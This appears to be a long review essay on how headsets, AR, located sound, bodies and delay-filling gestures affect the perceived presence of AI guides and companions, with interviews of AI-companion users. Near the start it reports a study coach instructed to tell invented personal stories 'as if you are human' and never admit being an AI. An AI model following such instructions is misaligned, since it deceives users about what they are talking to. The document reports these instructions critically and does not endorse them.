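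Even that gain can't be credited to the headset alone, because the people in the living room also spoke instead of typing, heard a voice, saw a face and had someone looking at them. A phone or video call with the coach might have produced most of the same connection. Lim and colleagues accurately describe their finding as an effect of "immersive VR and embodiment", but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

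Adding more cues may not help. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared supportive agents that had only a voice with versions that also had a human figure. On scales from 0 to 10, people on average rated the voice-only versions slightly higher for trust (7.5 against 7.05) and quality (7.5 against 7.0), and higher for effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). These are plain averages and the differences are modest, but they don't support the assumption that a body must add warmth. A stiff or badly timed figure may distract from a good voice. If the health coach's figure also distracted people, its voice helped more than the overall gain suggests.

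The coach's instructions also affect how the ratings should be interpreted. Lim and colleagues told it to share stories "as if you are human" and to "never say that you are an AI". The coach had the same instructions in both groups, so they don't bias the comparison in any obvious way. However, an invented anecdote may be more convincing from a figure with a face than from text. If so, an honest guide would gain less from having a body than this coach did. Participants knew they were dealing with an AI, so a high rating didn't mean they had been fooled into thinking the coach was human.

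### What the coach's visitors looked at and ate

Because people can report a feeling of connection that never affects what they do, Lim and colleagues also measured how long each participant looked at the coach inside the headset. By their model's estimates, men looked at a male coach for about half of the conversation and at a female coach for about 72% of it. Women looked at a male coach for about 73% of the conversation and at a female coach for about 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gaze is hard to control deliberately, so this is some evidence that the coach's body drew the kind of attention people give to other bodies. It is not evidence that anyone thought the coach had a mind, and a life-size picture might attract looks in the same way.

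After the session, the researchers offered everyone a snack as thanks, without saying that the choice was part of the experiment. They counted nuts and fruit snacks as healthy and biscuits as unhealthy. They had predicted that people would choose healthier snacks after a session with a coach of their own gender, but the results leaned the other way. Judging from the published estimates, 14 of the 18 people with a coach of the opposite gender chose a healthy snack, compared with 9 of the 19 with a coach of their own gender. The analysis left out three nonbinary participants.

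Lim and colleagues rightly call this result not statistically significant. Their text gives a p-value of .048 for the combined influence of the two genders, just under the conventional threshold of .05, but their table gives .064, just over it. The two figures probably come from two standard tests of the same effect, which can disagree in small samples. No comparison between individual groups came close to the threshold, and only six men had a female coach.

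The more important limit for judging the headset's influence is that the researchers analysed snack choices only among people who had worn one, so the experiment can't show whether meeting the coach in VR changed what people ate compared with typing to it. That would be worth knowing before assuming that greater presence makes the coach more persuasive. A more persuasive coach would be dangerous if a company used it to sell products.

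### Eighteen seconds with a waving figure

In *From 2D-Screens to VR*, Mal, Wolf and colleagues (2024) came closer to changing only the display. They showed students ten virtual figures: six realistic ones made from scans of volunteers in casual clothes, and four wooden mannequins painted in different colours. Each figure stood in a plain room for eleven seconds and then waved for seven. One group watched the figures as videos, and the other saw them in a headset at an apparent distance of 2.25 metres. After the researchers excluded some people for reasons such as knowing one of the volunteers, 65 participants remained in the screen group and 26 in the VR group. Everyone rated each of the ten figures from 1 to 7.

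| Rating (1 to 7) | Mannequin, screen | Mannequin, VR | Realistic, screen | Realistic, VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanness | 2.49 | 2.41 | 4.17 | 5.02 |
| Trust | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.78 | 4.36 |
| Sympathy | 4.11 | 3.74 | 4.13 | 4.71 |
| Eeriness | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.19 |

The headset group rated the realistic figures, which were scans of people, 0.85 points more human than the screen group did, while the painted mannequins' ratings barely differed. The screen group trusted the scanned figures only slightly more than the mannequins, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63. In the headset group, that gap grew to almost a full point because people trusted the scanned figures more, and the mannequins slightly less, than the screen group did.

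The headset's effect on trust depended on which figure people were looking at, which statisticians call an interaction. The headset tended to raise trust in the less crude figure but not in the crude one. Averaged over both kinds of figure, it had no clear effect. These results give a company no reason to expect that users will trust a crude figure more if it is moved from a phone to a headset.

Mal and colleagues suggest that people look at a life-size figure more as they would at a person, so they notice both what is right and what is wrong with it. The eeriness ratings only partly fit this explanation. On a screen, participants rated the realistic, scanned figures slightly creepier than the mannequins, possibly because of the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at something that looks almost human. In VR the difference disappeared. If a headset made every flaw more obvious, the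 realistic figures should have become creepier in VR, as some earlier studies had found. Perhaps these figures were good enough to withstand closer inspection. The realistic figures also moved their eyes and fingers, while the mannequins had fixed eyes and no fingers, so participants may have responded to the movement as much as to the faces.

The screen group took part online and the headset group came to a laboratory, which is a serious difference. Laboratory visits lasted 64 minutes on average, compared with 36 for online sessions. Women made up 20 of the 26 people in the headset group but only about half of the online group. In the health-coach experiment, women liked their coaches more than men did, so the headset group's larger share of women might explain the result.

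The interaction partly addresses that worry. If visitors to the laboratory had simply been more generous, they should have raised the mannequins' scores as well, and they did not. But people who travel to a laboratory and sit through a supervised session may also pay closer attention, and attentive raters tend to give better figures higher marks and worse ones lower marks, which is roughly what happened. Size may matter too, since a figure in a small video window might gain some of the same humanness on a wall-sized screen. Repeating the experiment with both displays in the same laboratory would deal with the differences between the groups, and adding a large screen would help separate the effect of size from that of the headset.

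The figures did not speak or respond to anyone, so "humanness" in this experiment is mainly a judgement about how a figure looks and moves, and people could rate even a mannequin highly on it. The trust ratings are first impressions, which could affect whether someone approaches a guide, but ten minutes of good or bad directions would probably matter more.

### Holding a conversation on both displays

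Fewer studies compare talking to the same agent on a screen and in a headset. In *The Impact of Virtual Reality in the Social Presence*, Guimarães, Prada and colleagues (2020) had participants question a virtual suspect in a simulated police interview and try to get as much information from him as possible. Participants reported more social presence in VR than on a computer screen, but they did not find the suspect significantly more believable. A thesis of the same title on the same experiment reports 31 participants.

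This is more direct evidence than the health coach provides, because the suspect had a body on both displays. But with 31 people, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, so the headset may have affected believability too. It is also quite possible that the headset affected only presence, since a suspect sitting across the table can feel more present while his answers sound just as canned as before. An interrogation gives people a reason to watch the suspect closely, and the headset may add less when a user mainly wants directions to the fountain.

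Some evidence concerns behavior as well as ratings. *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents used non-verbal cues to show whose turn it was to speak and who belonged to the conversation. The cues influenced how people behaved in VR but not on a desktop. This difference is plausible because an agent looking out of a flat screen seems to look at everyone in front of it, whereas a headset user can tell whether the agent is looking at her or at the person beside her. The headset gives people extra information that they use, but understanding the agent's glance may not make them feel any closer to it.

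### A pixie guide for desktop and headset users

The largest comparison involving AI guides took place on Cluster, a commercial platform where users build and visit virtual worlds. For *Navigation Pixie*, Yanagawa, Hiroi and colleagues (2025) released a small fairy-like guide there that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models. It greeted visitors by name, answered questions by voice or text, and led them wherever they asked to go. Ninety-nine people took part on desktop computers and 94 in headsets. Some used this free-form guide, and others used a version with the same language model that kept to a fixed route. A third group, on desktops only, explored without a guide.

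Yanagawa and colleagues conclude from ratings in two virtual worlds, a museum and a café in the sky, that headsets act as "cognitive amplifiers" for the perception of an agent's presence. Headset users rated the free-form guide as more human-like, alive and intelligent than the fixed-route guide in the café, but saw no significant difference between the two in the museum. On desktops, the free-form guide scored higher for liveliness and likeability in both worlds, but people did not rate it significantly more human-like. To explain these results, the researchers propose that museum visitors judge a guide by its information, whereas café visitors want company, and that immersion strengthens whichever standard applies.

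The study cannot establish this idea. The desktop and headset experiments were separate, and people joined the one that suited their equipment. Headset owners may already have cared more about virtual characters, and they were paid twice as much. Most importantly, the researchers compared the two guides within each display but never tested whether the difference between them was larger in a headset. One comparison can reach statistical significance while another just misses it, even if the two effects are almost the same size. The café groups had only 15 people each on desktop, compared with 21 in headsets, so a difference of the same size was more likely to reach significance in the headset experiment.

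Headset users in the café showed three significant differences out of a possible ten, more than chance alone would usually produce. This suggests that free conversation made a guide seem more human there. But the museum showed no significant differences, even though its groups, at 26 people each, were the largest in the project. If headsets generally strengthened the effect of free conversation, the effect should have appeared in both places.

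Behavior was much more similar across displays. On both desktops and headsets, people with the free-form guide stayed 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as the others and spent three to five times as long exploring freely. The freedom to ask questions and pick a destination seems to have mattered more for this than the display. Some users told the guide "see you later" or followed its account on the platform, hoping to meet it again. These are good examples of companion-like treatment, and Yanagawa and colleagues cite them as confirmation that a body in VR enhances social presence. These examples would support that claim only if people did such things less often without a headset or with a bodiless guide, and the researchers don't report how often those people did them.

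Headset users did write more about the guide's realism and their social connection with it, and phrases such as "it felt like exploring together" are close to the definition of co-presence. Over 70% of the participants used virtual-world platforms at least weekly. This makes their comments more valuable than those of first-time headset users, who may attribute their excitement about the headset to the guide. It could also be one reason the ratings differed so little, since regular visitors to virtual worlds are used to finding characters in them.

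### A figure in the user's own room

Augmented reality (AR) adds a figure to the user's view of their real surroundings, so it should do worse than VR if being surrounded by a virtual world is what makes an agent feel like someone. In *Interacting with LLM-powered virtual humans in AR and VR*, Quiros Ramirez, Wichert and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a virtual human driven by a language model on both kinds of display. People liked it more in AR and stood further away from it. The paper's summary also reports a difference in social presence, but doesn't give its direction.

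People normally leave some space around a stranger, so those who kept a greater distance in AR may have been treating the figure more like a real person. Or they may have kept back because the figure made them uneasy. The higher liking scores count against unease, though a person can find a figure pleasant and still be slightly startled to see it in the room.

People may also keep a greater distance in AR for reasons that have nothing to do with treating the figure as a person. AR glasses often have a narrow field of view, so users have to step back to see a whole body. People in VR tend to misjudge distances. In a real room, users can also see the furniture, which affects where they are willing to stand. An experimenter could check for all of these by replacing the virtual human with an object of the same size, such as a coat stand. If people kept the same extra distance from the coat stand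 in AR, the original result would be weak evidence about social behaviour.

Quiros Ramirez and colleagues also recorded heart-rate variability, the small changes in the time between heartbeats, and found that it shifted when people talked with the virtual human. They interpret this as higher arousal. Participants can't adjust their heart-rate variability to please the experimenter, but arousal can come from interest, embarrassment or the effort of thinking of something to say to a machine, so the shift doesn't show whether people felt accompanied.

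An earlier assessment of a conversational agent offers a possible reason for AR's advantage. In *Mixed or Virtual*, Sajjadi, Bagher and colleagues (2025) had four experts judge the same agent in VR and in mixed reality, which, like AR, places virtual figures among real objects. The experts thought that VR might give users a better overall experience, but that mixed reality might give stronger social presence, because users can see their own hands and body and the agent can refer to a real table in front of them. Four expert opinions can only suggest a hypothesis, but an easy test would be to let VR users see their own bodies. If the hypothesis is right, this should remove some of the difference in social presence.

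A larger crowdsourced study found no such contrast, but it measured something else. *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents* (2025) examined whether people would accept conversational agents in mixed or virtual reality and what would worry them. The researchers varied the setting, whether the agent used a language model or only basic voice commands, and where it processed the user's data. They did not find sufficient evidence that any of the three changed people's acceptance or concerns. People were generally willing to use such agents and worried most about location data. The lack of a clear difference doesn't prove that there is none, and a person can find two products equally acceptable while feeling more accompanied by one of them. It does suggest that the choice between mixed and virtual reality affects people's general attitude less than it affects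 where they stand during a conversation.

### Which agents gain from immersion

There is far more research on immersion in general than on agents, and it mostly concerns the sense of place. *How immersive is enough?* (Cummings and Bailenson, 2016) combined 115 results from 83 studies and found that more immersive technology has a medium-sized effect on presence, which it describes as "being there". Tracking the user's movements, showing each eye its own picture and widening the field of view had significantly more effect than most other improvements, including better images and sound. The difference of 1.7 in the health-coach experiment is well above a medium effect, conventionally about 0.5. This is probably because Lim and colleagues compared a headset with a text box, while most researchers compare one display with a somewhat better one.

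That strongly supports one half of the amplifier claim, and it extends fairly naturally to co-presence, since someone who feels that she is in the museum will more easily feel that the guide is there with her. Social presence seems to depend more on who the other party is. *Presence in video games*, a meta-analysis of game design, found that playing with a headset and motion controller instead of a monitor and an ordinary controller had a large effect on presence overall. The largest effect on social presence came from playing with humans instead of computer-controlled characters, followed by cooperating instead of competing. If that applies to guides, giving the user and the guide something to do together could build more connection than a better display would. But the game characters in those studies were mostly much worse at conversation than a current language model, so the advantage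 of human partners may have shrunk.

The evidence that a headset helps is strongest for realistic human figures that look at the user. Mal and colleagues found higher trust and sympathy for such figures, and the police suspect felt more socially present. There is little evidence that a headset helps simple or abstract figures, and it may reduce trust in them. Results for the pixie, which was neither realistic nor human, depended on which world its users visited. A guide dog like Giddy falls somewhere between these cases. It isn't human, but people know how a dog should move, so a headset could make both its charm and its stiffness more noticeable.

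The evidence that headsets increase human-like attribution is much weaker than the evidence that they increase presence. None of these comparisons shows that people in a headset are more likely to think that an agent has feelings or intentions. The humanness ratings in the waving experiment concern appearance and movement. The café result comes from a questionnaire in which people place an agent between pairs of words such as "fake" and "natural" or "machinelike" and "humanlike". Only one pair in its anthropomorphism scale, "unconscious" and "conscious", comes close to measuring whether people think the agent has a mind, and the published score averages it with the rest. Researchers could easily report that item separately. They could also ask people after the session whether the guide would mind if they left, and compare the answers across displays.

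A proper test would randomly assign people to meet the same language-model guide as a voice alone, as a voice with a body on a large screen, or as that voice and body in a headset or in AR. The guide's instructions, voice and response delay would be the same in every group. Each group would need about 64 people to give the test a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between any two. Comparing the voice alone with the large screen would show what the body adds, and comparing the screen, headset and AR would show what the display adds. Repeating the visits over several weeks would show whether any advantage lasts once the headset is familiar. The existing conversations lasted minutes, or half an hour at most in the pixie's worlds, which is too short to separate a lasting difference from the novelty of a character making eye contact.

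Such a test would still not settle the matter for the people Giddy guided. Of the three features that Cummings and Bailenson found most effective, two are visual: a separate picture for each eye and a wide field of view. These do nothing for a blind user, and nor do scanned faces or well-aimed glances. The third feature, tracking, lets footsteps and voices keep their direction as she turns her head. Any sense of company Giddy's blind users had must have come mostly from what they heard.

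## Sound, non-human forms and delays: which cues make an agent seem present

Sound alone can make an agent seem to be in the room. Cheng and colleagues had 24 participants talk with an agent they could hear but not see. In half of the conversations, the agent's voice came from a particular spot in the real room and moved around it. In the other half, it sounded the same in both ears, as on a phone call. Half of each kind also included footsteps, rustling clothes and the sounds of everyday activities such as pouring water or stapling papers (known in film-making as Foley). Each participant had one conversation in each of the four combinations.

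The researchers tried to make the sounds convincing. Ten cameras tracked the participant's head, so the voice stayed in place when she turned. Her headphones let her hear the real room as well. Beforehand, she walked around, wrote on the whiteboard and poured a glass of water, which helped her match the noises to real objects. She then sat in a swivel chair and chatted with the agent about a topic such as a recent holiday.

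After each conversation, participants filled in seven-point scales, mostly from the Networked Minds questionnaire. The numbers below are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a cue accounts for after setting aside the other cue and differences between people. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one.

| Rating | Voice located in the room | Sounds of activity |
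|---|---|---|
| Co-presence | Higher (0.16) | Higher (0.16) |
| Attention between user and agent | No clear effect | Lower (0.23) |
| Understanding each other's messages | No clear effect | Lower (0.11) |
| Understanding and sharing emotions | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Likeability | No clear effect | Lower (0.10) |
| Social attraction, such as wanting to talk again | No clear effect | Lower (0.09) |

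People reported the strongest sense of sharing the room with the agent when they heard both cues together. Hearing the voice from a specific location also made them turn their heads 12% more, and four said they had turned to look at the agent. Both findings support the co-presence ratings.

### Why "it is here" differs from "it is listening to me"

In the ratings, only the activity sounds made the agent seem less attentive, although the paper's summary could give the impression that both cues did. Thirteen participants said the agent seemed distracted. One of them felt "in the same room as the agent" but thought it was trying to do something else at the same time.

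The agent was equally attentive in every conversation, because a separate program played the sounds from a fixed script and the language model had no information about them. Participants reasonably, by human standards, took the sounds as signs of inattention. The direction of a voice or footstep shows where someone is, but people judge whether someone is listening by what that person does while they talk. A voice on the phone gives few clues about what else the speaker is doing, so the listener can assume they have the speaker's full attention. When an agent seems to have a body, people also expect that body to be doing something, and a sound such as stapling suggests inattention because people who staple papers during a conversation usually aren't listening closely.

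Another possible explanation is that the noise distracted participants. The activity sounds reduced participants' attention to the agent (0.21) more than they reduced the agent's apparent attention to participants (0.11), and participants also found the agent harder to understand. The interviews suggest that both explanations apply. An experimenter could separate them by playing equally loud sounds that nobody would attribute to the agent, such as traffic. If the agent still seemed inattentive, distraction would be the better explanation. One participant suggested saving the sounds for quiet moments, which might preserve co-presence with less harm to attention and understanding.

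### Having a body and knowing the room

Cheng and colleagues' agent moved around a room it had no information about. In *The Impact of a Contextually Aware Peer Agent on Users’ Loneliness*, Suzuki and Sumi tested whether information about the room matters, and whether a visible body does. Twenty-eight Japanese students wore a headset that showed them their real surroundings, a laboratory furnished like a student's flat, and imagined that a friend had come to visit. Each had four chats of about ten minutes, two with a voice alone and two with a voice and an anime-style figure that gestured, moved its lips and could sit down. In only one chat of each kind, the agent received camera images of the room, which let it comment on things like the lamp or the monitor.

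The body raised all three kinds of social presence that the researchers measured, while awareness of the room had no clear effect on any of them. The largest difference between the plain voice and the plain figure was 2.8 standard deviations, on a scale of how well people could observe the other party, but a voice gives people little to observe. On a more informative scale, which measured how actively people responded, the difference was 0.7 standard deviations, which is still substantial.

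People also reported less momentary loneliness after talking to the figure than after talking to the voice (partial eta squared 0.28). The questionnaire asked whether they felt, for example, accepted by the people around them. Awareness of the room had no clear effect on loneliness. Participants tended to feel less lonely after the chats in which they felt more social presence, but this correlation can't show which feeling led to the other.

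Suzuki and Sumi did not measure momentary loneliness before the first chat or after time spent without an agent. Their loneliness result therefore leaves unclear whether the figure made people less lonely than they would have been by themselves or the voice made them lonelier. The second explanation is plausible, because participants complained that they couldn't tell where the voice was and that it started talking without warning.

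Awareness of the room did make people feel more present in the place and made the conversation more natural, but it also caused slightly more discomfort, perhaps because remarks about their belongings made them feel watched. Of the 28 participants, 21 preferred a version that was aware of the room and 20 preferred one with a body (15 chose the version with both). A designer who looked only at social presence scores would drop a feature that most users wanted.

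The test of awareness was also uneven, because the aware figure could walk over to objects, point at them and react to how close the user stood, while the aware voice could do none of these. Some participants noticed that the figure's pointing missed its target, and this poor aim may have cancelled out some of the benefit of sharing attention with it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a body helps than that awareness does not.

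### How human the body needs to be

An anime character was enough to raise social presence, so a body does not have to be realistic to have this effect. Realism may even reduce presence. Arora and colleagues recount a 2003 experiment in which Kristine Nowak and Frank Biocca found that people reported more co-presence and social presence when their partner's image was less human-like than when it was highly human-like.

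The usual explanation is that when people see a realistic face, they expect realistic expressions, timing and conversation, and every lapse reminds them that something is wrong. They expect less from a crude face, so the same behaviour can satisfy them. If this is right, a human-like appearance is harmful only when the behaviour doesn't live up to it. Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues' finding that co-presence was lowest when an agent's appearance and behaviour were badly mismatched in realism supports this.

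The 2003 result is less secure than its reputation suggests, because an earlier study with the same design found the opposite. In *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Mental Models of Agents and Avatars* (Nowak, 2000), a dissertation that Biocca supervised, 134 students met a partner with a highly human-like image, a less human-like image or no image, and were told that either a person or a program controlled it. The students rated the partner with the less human-like image as less likeable, credible and co-present than the other two. The results may conflict because the dissertation measured the partner's apparent co-presence and the participant's own on separate scales, which can give different results. Designers should not treat the 2003 result as a rule, although *Context Matters!* (2026) still cites it as seminal in its discussion of how agents should look.

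The expectation account also implies that the best appearance will change as agents improve. Nowak and Biocca's result predates language models that can hold an open conversation, and a realistic face is less likely to disappoint people when the agent can answer almost anything. The better ratings that realistic figures received in a headset fit this idea, but those figures only waved, so people had little chance to find their behaviour disappointing.

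### A lamp that talks about itself

In *Speaking with Objects*, Lopez Garcia, Schott and colleagues went much further from the human form. They built a virtual copy of the office of Walter Gropius, the architect who founded the Bauhaus design school, and compared two ways of touring it. In one, a stylised human guide, modelled on a Bauhaus ballet costume, walked to each exhibit and described it. In the other, a lamp, a rug, a tapestry, a desk and two chairs spoke for themselves, each with its own voice, movements and temperament. Twenty-nine people took both tours, with different exhibits in each. The researchers analysed data from 28 of them, excluding one who had a phobia of puppets and animated objects.

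Overall social presence was almost identical, at 2.50 for the guide and 2.79 for the objects on a scale from −15 to 15. But on one of the scale's five items, people agreed more strongly that the objects seemed "sentient, conscious, and alive". The paper reports a small effect size of 0.135 for this difference. That is probably a mistake, because its non-significant results often have larger effect sizes. Converting the published test statistic in the usual way, 3.104 / √28, gives about 0.59, which is large.

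The objects and the human figure who served as guide differed in personality as well as form, so the experiment cannot show that a lamp's form makes it seem more conscious. The researchers had instructed the language model to make the lamp arrogant, the desk chair playful and the rug sad, while the guide was friendly and gave neutral information. Lopez Garcia and colleagues suspect that the emotions mattered more than the shapes. Visitors asked the objects questions such as "Do you like it here?", and the arrogant lamp received 44 questions, compared with 21 about the same lamp when the guide presented it. Separating the effect of form from that of emotion would require also testing an arrogant guide and a neutral lamp.

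The result complicates the idea that any mismatch reduces presence. A rug that converses fluently is an extreme mismatch, yet it did not reduce overall social presence on the tour. The expectation account explains this better, because people don't expect a rug to talk, so it can only exceed their expectations.

Twenty of the 28 participants enjoyed the objects more, and seven preferred the guide. *Context Matters!* overstates this finding when it reports that museum-goers preferred the non-human form "for conveying information about exhibited objects". Asked which version was better for learning, nine participants picked the guide, nine picked the objects and ten saw no difference. The guide was more useful for exploring. Participants asked it 49 questions about things other than the selected exhibit, but asked the objects only two questions that weren't about the objects themselves or their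 creators. One participant found it easier to adjust to a single character. The participants were young people from media informatics and related fields, who may have enjoyed an unusual interface more than the average museum visitor would.

### What to do while the answer is on its way

Even an agent with a well-chosen body has to do something while the language model produces its answer. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that waits of more than four seconds made conversations in VR worse. In the virtual café, where the wait was about two seconds, Arora and colleagues had 18 people talk to Alex under four conditions. During the wait, Alex tapped his fingers or folded his arms and looked around, said something like "hmm", had a loading spinner above his head, or continued his normal idle movements.

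The gestures scored 4.22 on a five-point scale of how lively Alex seemed, compared with 3.67 for idling, 3.44 for the spoken fillers and 3.39 for the spinner. They scored significantly higher than the fillers and the spinner, and people also found them less distracting than either. Alex also seemed more human-like with the gestures than with the spinner (3.83 against 3.00). One participant said it felt polite to wait when Alex looked as if he was thinking.

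Arora and colleagues conclude that the spinner reduced Alex's humanness. That would require a clear difference between the spinner and idling, but their scores (3.00 and 3.33) did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between the spinner and the gestures. Because the gestures did not score significantly higher than idling, the experiment, with 18 people, can't show that a two-second wait needs any signal. It also had no presence questionnaire, only single items about liveliness, humanness and similar impressions.

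In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents*, Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues (2025) tested ways to fill the delay before an agent answers. They had 24 people interview four virtual job candidates in VR. The candidates' answers were scripted to be similarly neutral, and each came after a delay of two, four or eight seconds. One candidate made thinking gestures and said "hmm" at every third question, and another only idled. The other two showed a progress bar, one on a visitor badge and the other in a thought bubble.

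Participants rated the candidate with thinking behaviour better on three presence scales and on humanness and naturalness, and they found its response time more appropriate. The progress bars did not increase presence, and they drew people's eyes away from the candidate's face. About two-thirds of participants preferred the thinking behaviour. Gestures may have helped more here than in the café because some waits were much longer, and an agent that idles for eight seconds can easily look broken. The occasional "hmm" may also have been less irritating than Alex's fillers, which came at random from a fixed list and sometimes didn't suit the conversation.

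Thinking gestures can mislead users, a drawback that neither experiment measured. A progress bar shows that a computer is working, whereas a thoughtful-looking figure acts out a mental process to cover a delay. This is fairly harmless if the user only wants to know whether the guide heard her. It matters more if she takes the pause as a sign that the guide has considered her question carefully, because the guide would make the same gesture before a careless answer.

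### An outgoing agent is not a more present one

Lopez Garcia and colleagues' result might suggest that a livelier personality makes any agent seem more present. *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (Kroczek, May and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by giving the same virtual man, Moritz, different instructions. Half of the 46 participants met an outgoing Moritz who talked a lot and asked follow-up questions, and the rest met a reserved Moritz with the same face and voice.

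People liked the outgoing Moritz more, at 58 against 41 on a 100-point scale, and spoke more words to him on each topic. Personality had no clear effect on social presence (partial eta squared 0.03), though the sample was large enough to detect only a medium-to-large effect reliably, so a small one remains possible. Even so, the results show that personality affected liking and talkativeness much more than the feeling of being with someone.

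The task had a clearer effect. Each participant made small talk with Moritz, then took a general-knowledge quiz that he could help with, then tried to change his preferences, such as whether he liked cats or dogs better. Social presence was higher during small talk than during the quiz, but people liked Moritz more during the quiz. A guide's work is more like the quiz than the small talk, so users may value a guide highly without feeling much connection to it.

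The tasks always came in the same order, so Moritz could have seemed less present because he had become familiar. In the quiz, he responded only when participants pressed a button, and for easy questions they asked for his help less than a quarter of the time. He may also have seemed less present partly because he was silent for much of the quiz.

### Tested cues and assumptions

Of these cues, a voice that comes from a particular location has the cleanest evidence, because Cheng and colleagues varied it without changing anything else. But the evidence supports an effect only on co-presence. The located voice did not make people like the agent more or feel better understood.

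The evidence for a visible body is strong, but it doesn't separate the effects of the body's individual features. Suzuki and Sumi's figure had a face, moving lips, gestures and a head that turned toward the user, and these all appeared and disappeared together. The experiment therefore can't show whether eye contact or accurate lip movement, which designers often assume are essential, contributed anything. There is good evidence for replacing progress bars with thinking gestures, and some evidence that these gestures work better than idling during long waits.

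There is little evidence that a more human-like form creates more presence, or that it creates less. None of these experiments included an animal, so they can't show whether a dog persona like the one in the virtual parks seems more present than a robot.

Most of this advice is still guesswork for blind users. Cheng and colleagues' participants could see, and three of them said that the empty room they saw contradicted what they heard. A blind user would not have that conflict, so a located voice might work even better for her. A silent thinking gesture would be no use to her. Spoken fillers could replace it, but in the café they did no better than idling. The dog's panting might work better. If it continued from the same spot while the guide prepared its answer, she could hear that the guide was still beside her, and the sound would not suggest that it was busy with something else.

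## People with AI companions consider giving them a body in the room

Nearly everyone in the experiments above talked to their agent on only one day. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year already has an idea of who it is, and a body might fit that idea or conflict with it. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 people who already had AI companions what they would want if those companions could leave the phone and appear in their kitchens, classrooms and cars.

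### Everyday photographs with a companion added

Chen and colleagues recruited twelve men and five women through Reddit forums about AI companions. Fourteen were under 35. Ten had used a companion for more than a year, and 13 spent at least half an hour a day with it. Eight used Replika, a chatbot app with a customisable figure, and others used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Twelve people called the companion a close friend and five called the relationship romantic.

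The researchers asked participants to imagine owning mixed-reality glasses that could place their companion in their real surroundings. For three weeks, they kept a diary of moments when they talked to the companion or would have liked to, often with a photo of the place. They also noted what form the companion should take there and who should be able to see it. The researchers then used generative AI to add the companion to some of the photos, and discussed the edited pictures with each person for about an hour. One woman would not let the researchers run her photos through an AI tool, so she made her own pictures.

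Nobody wore the glasses or met a companion with a body in the room, so the answers describe imagined use, and people are often wrong about how they will react to something they have never tried. The pictures may also have made the idea more appealing, because the researchers based them on what each person had asked for and a still image can't show faults such as a two-second delay or a companion pointing at the wrong shelf. The answers are better evidence of what these users value in their existing relationships than of how they would react to an embodied companion.

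### Welcome in the bedroom, dangerous at the stove

Sixteen of the 17 expected a body to bring emotional comfort, mainly because the companion would seem nearby. One man with a Replika girlfriend looked at the picture of his bedroom and described "having a sense of a presence somebody around". Visible figures and located voices increased this feeling, called co-presence, in the experiments. Several people thought a life-size human figure would feel closest. But a woman over 65 with an AI partner wanted a ball of blue flame that pulsed when it spoke, and two others also described comfort from a non-human form.

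The same people wanted the body to disappear in many places. A man who pictured his companion in the kitchen decided it should be only a voice there, because a figure might distract him and make him burn the food. A young woman would happily text her companion from the bathtub but never wanted its 3D figure in the bathroom. She would also be frightened if it came up behind her silently, so she asked for footsteps that would let her know where it was. Such sounds made Cheng and colleagues' agent seem less attentive, but she might accept that, since she wanted them for her own security, not for better conversation.

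Four people liked the idea of their companion growing older, at least up to a point, because the change would mark their time together. Five wanted it to stay as it was, and one of them worried that an altered face would no longer give him the same emotional support. These five seem to be attached partly to the companion's appearance, which is a reason for developers to let users decide whether it changes.

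Three men also thought they would lose something if their companion had any fixed body. "With voice only, I get to imagine its look, personality", said the one who had liked the company in his bedroom. Another thought too much of a body might "break the fantasies". Presence questionnaires would miss this loss, because they measure whether the companion seems to be there, not how much the user enjoyed imagining it.

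People worried more about their companion's advice once they pictured the companion standing beside them. One participant said that if it pointed him in the wrong direction, "I might follow without questioning it". He mentioned being led away from an emergency exit or into traffic. This is the fear that applies most directly to AI guides for blind people, who often can't check where a guide is taking them. An experiment could test whether a body makes people less careful by having an embodied guide and a plain voice give the same wrong directions.

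Participants also talked about emotional dependence, privacy and neglecting real people. The interviewers had given them a list of such risks to rank, so their reasons are more informative than the topics they raised. One man ranked privacy above emotional harm because feelings may fade, while a leaked secret could "affect you forever". Another thought that a voice keeps reminding the user that it isn't human, and that a body would remove the reminder. Two men also thought that people who find socialising hard could benefit from using an embodied companion to practise patience or conversation.

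### When other people can see it

A chatbot on a phone is private unless someone reads the screen, but the imagined glasses could show the companion to people nearby who also wore them. Participants had to decide who would see it. In formal or sensitive settings, 11 wanted to be the only one who could. In some trusted or public settings, 11 would show it to people they had approved, and in relaxed settings, such as a badminton court, six would let anyone nearby see it.

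They mostly feared what others would think of them on seeing the figure. The young woman who wanted footsteps thought people would conclude that she couldn't manage normal relationships. The woman with the blue flame said of appearing in public with an AI, "I don't want to be a target". She thought strangers would accept a flame more easily than a transparent human, which they might take for a ghost. For a similar reason, one man would bring his companion to a restaurant as a lion. Users might therefore choose a form that feels less close but is easier to explain.

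Bystanders could also talk to the companion. One man would let it answer simple questions, such as whether he was at home, but nothing more complicated, because it knew too much about him. Another expected it to ask his permission before it answered anything private. A chatbot on a phone doesn't pose this problem in quite the same way, because its user decides when to hand over the phone.

People already hide AI relationships, so these fears don't come only from the edited photographs. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed a different group of 17 adults with experience of an AI partner. One, an American saleswoman, had ordered custom-made wedding rings and held a ceremony with her AI partner. She is afraid to wear the rings around her human husband because words the AI chose are engraved inside. A visible figure would be much harder to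 explain away than a ring. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, also found that many felt ashamed because they believed that others looked down on dating an AI.

### A bodyguard that harassers can see

People who want protection see a companion's visibility differently. In social VR, a harasser can walk up to someone's avatar and mimic grabbing it. Users can mute, block or report the harasser, but mostly after the harm has begun. For *Comforting and Small Like a House Cat* (2025), Guo Freeman and colleagues interviewed 20 women about how an AI companion might help. *Safety vs. Social Image* (Zhang, Killough and colleagues, 2026) lists the four roles the women imagined: accessible, informational, emotionally supportive and protective.

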